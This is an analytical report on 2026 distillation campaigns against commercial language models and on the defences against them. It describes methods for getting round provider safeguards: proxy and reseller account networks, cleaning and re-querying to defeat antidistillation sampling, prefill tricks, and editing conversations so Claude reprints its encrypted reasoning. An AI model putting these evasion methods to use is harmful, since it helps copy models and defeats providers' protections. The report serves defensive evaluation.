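OpenAI reported similar evasion in a memorandum to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek use third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. Taipei Times (2026) concluded from the memorandum that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not solved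 the problem.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In a February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek were for Claude to grade answers, and such grades can be used to train another model.

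Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently had reliable enough access to choose which model to copy.

Google published a report on the same day as OpenAI's memorandum. According to Computer Weekly, the report described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English.

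Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories, all based in China, and gave volumes for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

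These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, so the measures Anthropic announced in February didn't end the copying. The increase doesn't prove that copying grew twelvefold, because Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it, and the February report did not state how long the campaigns it described had lasted.

The companies did more with Claude than collect question-and-answer pairs for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its research infrastructure, which is unauthorised use but not distillation.

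### Why limits per account fail

A rate limit restricts how many requests one account can make. RAND includes a limit of this kind among its measures for SL3. But the February figures average out to fairly light use:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000\ \text{exchanges}}{24{,}000\ \text{accounts}} \approx 670\ \text{exchanges per account}$$

Even if the copiers had made all of these exchanges in a single month, each account would have averaged about 22 a day. A programmer who uses an AI assistant can easily exceed that. Some accounts may have been much busier than the average, but Anthropic didn't publish the distribution.

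If each account is limited to $L$ exchanges, a copier who needs $Q$ exchanges needs $Q/L$ accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, 16 million exchanges in 30 days would take about 5,300 accounts, roughly a quarter of the number one proxy network was already running. The limit hardly matters for a smaller copy, since 100 accounts could collect in one day the 10,000 answers that Jiang used to train a student model. To keep 24,000 accounts below 10,000 exchanges in total, the provider would have to allow less than one exchange per account.

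The September report allows the same calculation for individual campaigns. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through its 5,380 accounts, or between five and six a day per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A strict limit on each account's use would have caught Alibaba's accounts, but it would also have blocked companies that run Claude inside their own software, and Alibaba could have spread the same traffic over more accounts. Such a limit therefore raises the number of accounts a copier has to buy, and helps most when accounts are expensive or hard to replace.

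Stricter controls have had more effect. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Its Fable model is on general sale but has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. Zhipu's employees had judged that both had weaker safeguards.

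Neither case clearly shows that a control works. Copiers may have ignored Mythos for other reasons, and Zhipu still got its training data elsewhere. But the Mythos case fits the reasoning behind the SL5 draft, where the protected network has no public customers. A provider can make access control much more effective by selling to fewer people, but it loses the business of those it excludes.

### Transcripts bought from other people

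All four controls act on whoever sends the request, so a copier can avoid them by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with the model.

Suppose a programmer in a country where Claude is available pays a reseller for access and asks for help with a bug. The request is genuine, and nothing in it suggests copying. The reseller forwards it to Claude, returns the answer and keeps a copy of both. Later it sells thousands of these copies to a laboratory, which trains a model on them. The laboratory never held an account, so the provider can't identify, limit or ban it. In the terms Libon and colleagues use for threat models, the laboratory's query budget is zero.

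Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that its purpose was to collect conversations.

A provider can still look for resellers, and Anthropic says it does. Finding one stops only future collection, because the transcripts it has already saved remain for sale. The search also doesn't stop a legitimate application from recording and selling its users' conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) identifies purchases of such transcripts as a main reason stopping distillation altogether may be impossible.

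A copier who buys transcripts is limited to the questions customers happened to ask. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi avoided part of this problem by saving conversations between its own models and their users, then sending the same requests to Claude to get better answers. This gave Xiaomi the kind of questions its own customers ask, but it had to send the requests itself and so needed more than 1,500 accounts.

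### The White House memorandum

Companies can ban accounts but can't punish a laboratory in another country. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to The Next Web, it committed the government to sharing intelligence about such campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable.

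Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them. These penalties could discourage copying that access controls fail to block, and could also apply to a laboratory that buys its transcripts. But they depend on the government correctly identifying the laboratory.

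By September the US cybersecurity agency CISA had published recommendations for detecting and preventing distillation, but Tom's Hardware reported that efforts to impose sanctions had not yet produced anything official. China had rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

### How far to trust the figures

Almost all of these figures come from companies that say they are the victims. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in its February report from network addresses, details recorded with each request, and shared infrastructure, and that other companies confirmed some of the identifications. For example, it says the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. Outsiders can't check this because the logs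 are private. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them in February about OpenAI's accusations.

The accounts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support one another to some extent. All three describe large-scale distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both name DeepSeek and describe resellers. However, the companies share information with one another and compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic also cites the distillation campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already favoured.

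Attributing an exchange to a particular laboratory is harder than showing that copying occurred. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different customers use the same proxy services. The overall volume could therefore be about right even if the share assigned to one laboratory is wrong.

Critics also object that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese laboratories, and none had replied by publication. The objection is relevant to who deserves sympathy or legal protection, but not to whether the copying happened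 or whether access controls can stop it.

How much the rival models gained from copying is also unsettled. In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has since added that, in its own research, distillation brought large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes large gains by the accused laboratories plausible but doesn't measure them. Mahmood (2026) testified to Congress that DeepSeek had created its R1 model through distillation and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. External data can come from many sources, so that description alone doesn't show how much came from an American model.

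Even in the White House memorandum, Kratsios wrote that the copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, but can produce similar ones to sell at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The number of exchanges shows how much effort a laboratory put into copying, but not how much it gained. That depends on which answers it kept, how it trained on them and how good its model already was, and none of the companies' reports can establish the gain from the outside.

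## Does altering or hiding a model's outputs stop copying?

Altering a model's answers hurts a student model trained on them as received, but much less if the copier first cleans them up or asks again. Hiding the reasoning behind the answers has worked better. In one experiment, it more than halved a student model's math score, and Anthropic says its new protections for Claude's reasoning have cut what copiers collect by 90 to 99%. But customers still receive the answers, and a copier can train on those alone.

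### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, alters an answer as the teacher generates it. The teacher draws each token from probabilities adjusted to favour tokens that would make a student worse. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy student, as a stand-in.

Libon and colleagues give the adjusted probability of a token $y$ as

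$$\tilde p(y)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\log p(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, given the text so far. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the sampling is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\lambda$ at zero, the formula gives ordinary sampling. The new part is $\Delta(y)$, which the provider estimates from the proxy student:

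$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y) - \log p_{\phi-\epsilon g}(y)}{2\epsilon}$$

The proxy's weights are $\phi$, and $g$ is the gradient of its loss, the direction in which changing the weights increases its errors fastest. The provider computes $g$ once, in advance. Then, for every token of every answer, it runs the proxy twice, first with the weights moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, then with them moved the same distance in the opposite direction. The first version is slightly worse than the original proxy, and the second is slightly better. A token gets a positive $\Delta$, and so a bonus, if the worse version gives it a higher probability than the better version does.

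It isn't obvious why a token that a worse model prefers should also make a student worse. Suppose a copier trained the proxy on the token $y$. Training would move the weights a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and the loss would change by about

$$\eta \; g \cdot \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(y)$$

The formula for $\Delta(y)$ estimates the same product, $g \cdot \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(y)$. The provider can therefore use $\Delta$ to estimate how much one small training step on that token would harm the proxy, without taking the step.

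Take the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the third token has a $\Delta$ of 20, the others have 0, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 1. The third token's bonus of 2 makes its logit equal to the first token's, and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If the teacher had favoured the first token more strongly, with logits of 6, 1 and 0, the same bonus would have raised the third token's probability only to 0.02. The defence therefore mostly changes the output where the teacher doesn't strongly favour one token.

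The published results come from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher solved about 90% of them without the defence. When the defence was strong enough to lower that to 70%, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy and did worse than before it was trained on the teacher's outputs. Random errors alone don't explain this, because the student's accuracy hardly fell when a higher temperature caused the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the proxy doesn't need to come from the same developer as the copier's model.

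At that strength, the protection gives honest customers wrong answers to three problems in ten instead of one in ten, and the provider has to run the proxy two extra times for every token.

### Cleaning up the answers

The original experiment assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. In 2026, Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich repeated it with the same models and training settings but a more resourceful copier. They kept the number of questions at 5,231 and varied the total number of queries from 5,231 to four times that, so the copier could ask a question more than once. They didn't limit what the copier did with the answers, since a provider can't control what people do on their own computers. The interface returned plain text, and in some runs it also let the copier supply the opening of the answer. They tested the defense at five strengths,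 all mild enough for the teacher model to keep at least 70% accuracy.

They began with a copier who still asks each question only once. The defence often leaves visible rubbish in the text. In one example, the teacher correctly works out that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then adds "Palest" and line after line of "xD". Once a model starts repeating itself, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, so it may carry on until it reaches the length limit.

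A short program can remove most of this. The researchers' version shortened any run of five or more identical characters to one, deleted repeated lines, and kept only one copy of repeated phrases of up to six tokens. It made three passes over each answer and needed no knowledge of the defence. With this change alone, the student scored above its untrained level at all five strengths. Much of the apparent effect of Savani and colleagues' defence, which was to make training on the teacher's answers worse than no training, came from text that any careful copier would have removed.

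Libon and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of cleaning the text. The most effective used a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out noisy tokens to delete. It wasn't allowed to add text, so it couldn't teach the student anything itself. Combined with removing repetitions, this made the student's losses roughly equal to the teacher's, which defeats the defence's purpose of hurting copiers more than customers. But deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse, and discarding answers that ended in a wrong result made little difference.

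### Asking again

A copier can also repeat a question when the answer is wrong. With only 5,231 queries for 5,231 questions, this gained almost nothing, because every repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new question. With twice as many queries, the copier could ask every question and still have queries left for repeats. The student then recovered nearly all the accuracy it would have had without the defence at the three mildest settings. At those settings, whether antidistillation sampling works depends mostly on whether the copier can make about 5,000 more queries.

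Libon and colleagues argue that a provider should expect at least some repeats, because the defence forces honest customers to make them too. Suppose each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. A customer who keeps asking until the answer is right needs, on average,

$$1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43 \text{ queries}$$

For 5,231 questions, that comes to about 7,470 queries. A provider that allows its customers this many queries has no reason to assume that a copier will use fewer. Libon and colleagues call this number of queries the matched-utility budget, and it grows as the defence gets stronger.

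The sum gives a minimum, because some questions are harder than others. If the teacher gets half of the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of attempts is 1.64. The researchers estimated the budget from the number of attempts the teacher needed. They counted only the questions it solved within 16 tries, over 90% of the total, so their estimate is also too low. With this budget, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings, where the mistakes harm customers most. The researchers interpolated this result from the budgets they had tested and didn't train separate students for it.

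The argument is weaker when the person asking can't tell whether an answer is right. GSM8K comes with correct answers, so the copier in the experiment knew which questions to repeat. A company copying legal advice or literary style has no answer key, although it could compare several answers to the same question. Honest customers often can't check the answers either, and they won't ask again about a mistake they haven't noticed. In those cases the defence slows the copier more, but customers also act on more wrong answers.

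### Starting the answer for the model

In the runs with prefill, which lets a user supply the first words of an answer, Libon and colleagues had the copier start every answer with the word "First". The student's accuracy rose by about 5 more percentage points at every query budget, and at the larger budgets it recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

The reason is the same as in the three-token example. A teacher starting from nothing has many reasonable ways to begin, so its probabilities are spread out and a small bonus can push a bad token to the top. Once the answer begins with "First", both the next token and later ones are more predictable. The researchers confirmed this by counting how often the defence changed the teacher's most probable token, which happened less often with the prefill.

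| What the copier adds | Extra queries | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of repetitions | None | Scores above its untrained level at all five strengths |
| Repeats of wrongly answered questions | 5,231 | Recovers almost fully at the three mildest strengths |
| "First" at the start of each answer | None | Gains about 5 more percentage points |

A provider can close this last gap with an ordinary patch. Anthropic removed prefill from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, while DeepSeek still offers it. Removing prefill doesn't stop a copier from cleaning up the text or asking again.

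A provider could also strengthen the defence. At one setting above the range Libon and colleagues considered usable, extra queries barely helped the copier, because repeats rarely produced a clean answer. But at that setting the teacher solved only 67% of the problems within 16 attempts, and few customers would pay for such a service.

The study covers one defence, one kind of mathematics and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers weren't looking for the strongest possible attack. But it shows that the original evaluation overstated the protection, even against a copier with the same number of queries.

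### Defences that leave less to clean up

Antidistillation sampling is easy to clean up partly because it damages the text in obvious ways. Other defences are designed to produce answers that read normally. DOGe, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2025, trains the teacher further before anyone uses it, so that its ordinary answers become worse training material. Trace rewriting, by Ma and colleagues, changes the reasoning after the teacher has written it. An earlier version, by Ding and colleagues, removed the remarks that a model makes to itself, such as "hmm" and "wait".

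A copier can't simply delete the damage from a fluent, correct explanation, so these methods may hold up better. But according to Libon and colleagues, the original tests covered only a copier who asks once and trains on the unedited text, so the results can't show how much protection a provider would get in practice.

Allouah and colleagues examined a copier who adapts, in *The Distillation Game* (2026). They treat distillation as a contest in which the provider chooses how to alter the answers and the student then chooses how to learn from them. Their student doesn't count every answer equally. It estimates how much it would learn from each one and gives the more useful ones greater weight in training. In the training loss, this means multiplying each answer's contribution by a weight:

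$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An ordinary student sets every $w_i$ to 1. If an alteration spoils some answers more than others, a student with well-chosen weights can learn mainly from the less damaged ones. Libon and colleagues report that antidistillation defences were significantly less effective against this student than they had appeared in the usual tests. Like removing repetitions, the weighting happens on the copier's own computers and requires no extra queries.

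A provider could try to make repeated questions useless by always returning the same altered answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, analyse a version of this defence that adds random noise to the model scores an API returns. If the noise is fresh for each query, a copier can ask the same question $M$ times and average the results, which divides the variance of the noise by $M$. Wang and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee the same precision with fewer queries.

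If the question determines the noise, all ten replies are identical and averaging them doesn't reduce the noise. The copier then has to find near-duplicates of the question that get almost the same scores from the undefended model. This makes copying more work, but the proof covers only recovering the scores for a single question. Someone training a student model uses thousands of different questions, and the noise can partly average out across them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved a minimum number of queries for copying a whole model this way.

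The provider would add the noise only for accounts that look suspicious. Honest customers would then get unaltered answers, and an account flagged by mistake would get noisy answers instead of a ban. Limiting antidistillation sampling to suspicious accounts would likewise remove its main drawback, as long as the provider could find the copiers.

### Taking out the working

Instead of altering an answer, a provider can send less of it. Jiang compared the two approaches by applying each defence to the same teacher answers, so that only the defence differed between students. The nine versions covered paraphrasing, wrong answers, removing the working and limiting length.

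Jiang scored each version on mathematics, programming and conversation, which gave 27 results. In 26 of them, the student scored at least 93% as high as it would have with no defence. The exception was mathematics with the working removed, where the student solved 31.4% of the problems instead of 67.8%.

Paraphrasing had no consistent effect. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student solved 69.4% of the 500 mathematics problems, eight more than with no defence, which could easily be chance. The student learns how to solve a problem, and rewording a solution doesn't remove the method.

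Wrong answers harmed conversation most. Jiang asked the teacher to solve a problem but arrive at a wrong result, so that the false answers would look like the real ones. When they made up 30% of the training file, the student's conversation rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a gain of four tasks out of 164. A provider using this defence on everyone would have to give its customers wrong answers 30% of the time too.

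Removing the reasoning steps from a model's outputs did not reduce how well a student model learned programming. The answer to a mathematics problem can be just a number, but a working program contains the steps for solving the problem. The student therefore still has a complete example even when the comments are removed. The same should apply to other tasks where the finished product shows how to do the work, such as writing a contract or a summary.

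The drop in mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4% may also overstate what the copier loses. A student trained on bare numbers learns to answer with bare numbers, and language models generally do worse at mathematics when they skip the steps, so part of the drop could come from this habit rather than from missing knowledge. A copier could try to avoid the habit by having the student write its own working and training it on the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. Jiang tested only a copier who trains directly on the replies, and only with a teacher and student from the same family of models.

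Jiang's defence also withholds more than commercial services do. The teacher's separate reasoning mode was switched off, so the defence removed working from the visible answer. Companies that hide a model's reasoning trace usually still let the model explain its answer, so the 31.4% does not estimate how well hiding the trace protects a commercial model.

### How providers hide reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic replace some reasoning traces with summaries. A summary might record that the model tried two methods and chose the second, but omit the calculations. According to Libon and colleagues, source code leaked in March 2026 showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also summarises the reasoning between uses of other software. The leaked code contained another defence, which adds definitions of invented tools to the model's instructions.

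The full reasoning still has to be kept somewhere, because the model may need it later in the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains how this created a weakness. Claude's API returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer can't read. To continue the conversation, the customer's software sends the block back with the earlier messages, and Claude can then use the reasoning again.

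A copier found a way around the encryption by editing the conversation. Suppose Claude has solved a difficult programming problem, and the copier has the encrypted reasoning. The copier sends it back to Claude, but rewrites the messages before it to make Claude repeat that reasoning. Claude can read the encrypted text, so it may then print the reasoning as an ordinary answer. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique in distillation campaigns.

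Anthropic's API now checks that a block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error, or leaves out the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all API accounts. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw most of the abuse there, but this gives copiers a reason to buy or steal older accounts.

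Anthropic also limits which accounts and models can use a block of reasoning. On four of its models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so copiers whose accounts get banned can't use their collected blocks from new accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, adds that older Claude models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. Otherwise, a copier could get the reasoning from a strong model and have a more compliant one print it.

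These checks resemble ordinary software patches. The API can compare two conversations exactly, without judging what anyone intends. But the checks only protect reasoning that Claude has already written and encrypted. A copier can still ask Claude in ordinary words to explain each step.

### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's two-stage classifier for requests of that kind. It looks for both direct and disguised requests, according to KultureGeek, and Anthropic had teams inside and outside the company try to get past it, then fixed the gaps they found.

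Anthropic also acts against accounts. It looks for similar wording, shared payment methods and matching request times across accounts, and has banned tens of thousands of them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, another French report, some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began. Anthropic may also cap suspicious customers' usage. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that it blocks, so that a copier can no longer test variations for free.

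On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave a first estimate, based on "early evidence", that copiers were collecting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more precise version, that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This is the same 90 to 99% reduction.

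The estimate therefore covers only reasoning. Anthropic regards reasoning as the most valuable material for training another model, so a large cut matters. But the estimate excludes finished programs collected without reasoning, exchanges that a laboratory buys from data vendors, and anything copiers take from other companies' models. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measures extraction on its own platform, so copiers may have gone elsewhere.

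Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects, so its count may overstate the decline. Suppose copiers used to extract 1,000 reasoning traces a day and Anthropic detected 900. If they now extract 100 and it detects 9, its count has fallen by 99%, while the true number has fallen by 90%. Such an error is plausible because the copiers who remain after a wave of bans are likely to be the hardest to detect. Anthropic may have corrected for it, but outsiders can't check.

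Even if reasoning tokens did fall by 99%, copiers may still get enough to make a useful copy. Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to five laboratories in its September report. It doesn't claim that exchanges have fallen as much as reasoning tokens, but if they had, 1.9 million would remain, more than ten times the number it attributed to DeepSeek in February. Copiers also keep what they collected before the new measures. Zhipu had already built GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says drew on the hacking skills of American models. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable freely available model for cyberattacks at the time.

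According to KultureGeek, nobody outside Anthropic had audited the 90 to 99% figure when the company published it, and Clubic notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its defences work, but also in knowing if they don't. An independent test would have to include copiers who know about the new rules, and measure how good a student model they could still train.

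OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers that adapted to the defences tried to recover reasoning a model had written in answer to an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At these rates, a copier who made a million attempts would get about 540,000 reasoning traces from the first model and 2,000 from the second.

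A test like this doesn't depend on how many real copiers the company notices. But OpenAI chose the attackers itself, and they tried only one way of obtaining the reasoning. The two results also come from different models, so the change may not be due to the safeguards alone. OpenAI also warns that, even with the reasoning hidden, a student model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that are useful for attacks.

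### What honest customers pay

Hiding reasoning leaves the answers correct, which is a clear advantage over antidistillation sampling. The drawbacks mainly affect developers who build software on the model. Many programs replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, because the conversation may become too large for the model to read. Others insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through. All of these changes can alter the text before a thinking block and trigger the new error.

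Anthropic offers its own versions of some of these functions, which don't trigger it. Developers who haven't switched yet can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then has to continue without it. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the amount of text Claude writes, which developers pay for. Someone who changes accounts during a Claude Code session may also get a slower and more expensive next answer. Customers also benefit somewhat, because the API can reuse earlier computation when a conversation stays unchanged.

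The classifier also blocks some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts the rate at less than 0.1%. If that refers to the share of legitimate requests, a business that sends 100,000 a day could lose up to 100 of them. People who study how language models reason may be blocked more often, since their questions are more likely to look like extraction. Under the new billing rules, customers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake.

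Anthropic says it has given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copying networks. According to Clubic, it also acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the new protections will withstand new techniques. That may differ between the protections, because comparing two conversations works the same way however a copier words a request, while the classifier has to recognise wordings that nobody has tried yet.

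## Is the attack surface of a language model really unbounded?

A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could test, but this alone doesn't force a filter to miss harmful ones, because a single rule can cover prompts that nobody has written yet. The mathematical proof that NIST announced in June 2026 doesn't support its conclusion that some prompt will always defeat any finite set of guardrails. Other researchers have proved narrower limits on what filters can do, but these matter little for most model copying, because a copier can use prompts that filters are supposed to allow.

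### Counting the prompts

The attack surface of a system is all the inputs and channels through which someone could attack it. For a language model, the main channel is the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, the number of different prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

A 20-token prompt is only about 15 English words long. A billion computers that each tested a billion of these prompts per second would need $10^{82}$ seconds to test them all, and the universe is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

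So nobody can try every prompt to show that a filter works. But there are also $10^{100}$ whole numbers with up to 100 digits, and a program can determine whether each one is even from its last digit. Its author doesn't have to test every number, because the rule covers them all. The patch for SQL injection likewise works for every name a visitor might type.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, partly because nobody can list all the inputs. That reason overlooks rules that cover unlisted inputs.

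The count also treats two prompts that differ by one comma as separate attacks, although one patch might stop both. More importantly, counting prompts can't show whether some rule can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the way the last digit separates even numbers from odd ones.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025) tries to settle this question in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* with a proof modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, and the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026). Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of this theorem, which is about the length of computer programs.

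The proof starts with a policy that forbids some prompts and allows the rest. A checker $C$ represents the guardrails that enforce the policy, and Vassilev defines guardrails broadly enough to include monitoring. The checker takes a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$, and returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of $T$ that the checker can verify.

Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts if prompts can be of any length. If there were only finitely many, there would be a longest one. But someone could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, followed by an instruction to ignore that sentence. The result would be a longer prompt with the same forbidden request, so the original couldn't have been the longest.

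The next step is about how short a program can be and still print a given prompt. A prompt that repeats the letter "a" a million times is long, but a very short program can print it. A million random letters have no such shortcut, so a program that prints them has to contain nearly all of that information. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, Vassilev considers this statement:

$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

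Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, $T$ must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Now imagine a search program that works through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some prompt, the program prints that prompt and stops. Suppose $n$ is one million. Writing this number into the program takes 20 bits, and if the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would have printed a prompt that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can print. The checker accepts only true statements, so this can't happen and the search must run forever. It follows that for infinitely many forbidden prompts, $T$ is true but

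$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every proof } p$$

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Vassilev points out that the largest windows hold a library shelf of text, so no organisation could test every prompt that fits. A further theorem applies the same search to the prompts within the window. Because there are finitely many, the programs of up to $n$ bits might together output every forbidden prompt, which would make $T$ false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker never accepts $T$. But a checker that rejects a false statement hasn't failed. If $T$ is true for some prompt, the original argument still works, provided $n$ is larger than the length of the search program.

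### NIST's announcement

On 9 June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* publicized the result. In it, Vassilev says that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated this claim, including Help Net Security in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

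In response, NIST recommends that red teams, people who attack a system to test it, search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating the guardrails against the prompts these teams find. It also recommends that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev adds that the proof does not show attackers how to find one.

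The first two measures amount to finding weaknesses and patching them, so NIST still recommends patching, and doing so continuously. The proof can't show whether continuous patching will succeed, because it contains no estimate of how many harmful prompts remain after each update or how hard they are to find.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The following objections come from examining the proof, not from published replies to it. The main one is that the statement the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, whereas a filter has to establish that the policy forbids the prompt in order to block it. Vassilev mentions that a prompt being forbidden is an example of a statement a checker might verify, but the proof doesn't use it.

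Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the letters "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, because anyone can add words to one, but a filter that searches for those four letters blocks all of them and nothing else. Vassilev's theorem still applies, so the guardrails can't verify every true statement about how long a program must be to print one of these prompts, but no forbidden prompt gets past the filter. This would be a poor policy, since it blocks historians and misses misspellings, but Vassilev's conclusion is meant to hold for any policy.

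A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, because it is finite and no adversarial prompt can defeat it. Nobody would pay for a model behind such a filter, so a useful theorem about the limits of filters must require them to let harmless prompts through, which Vassilev's theorem does not.

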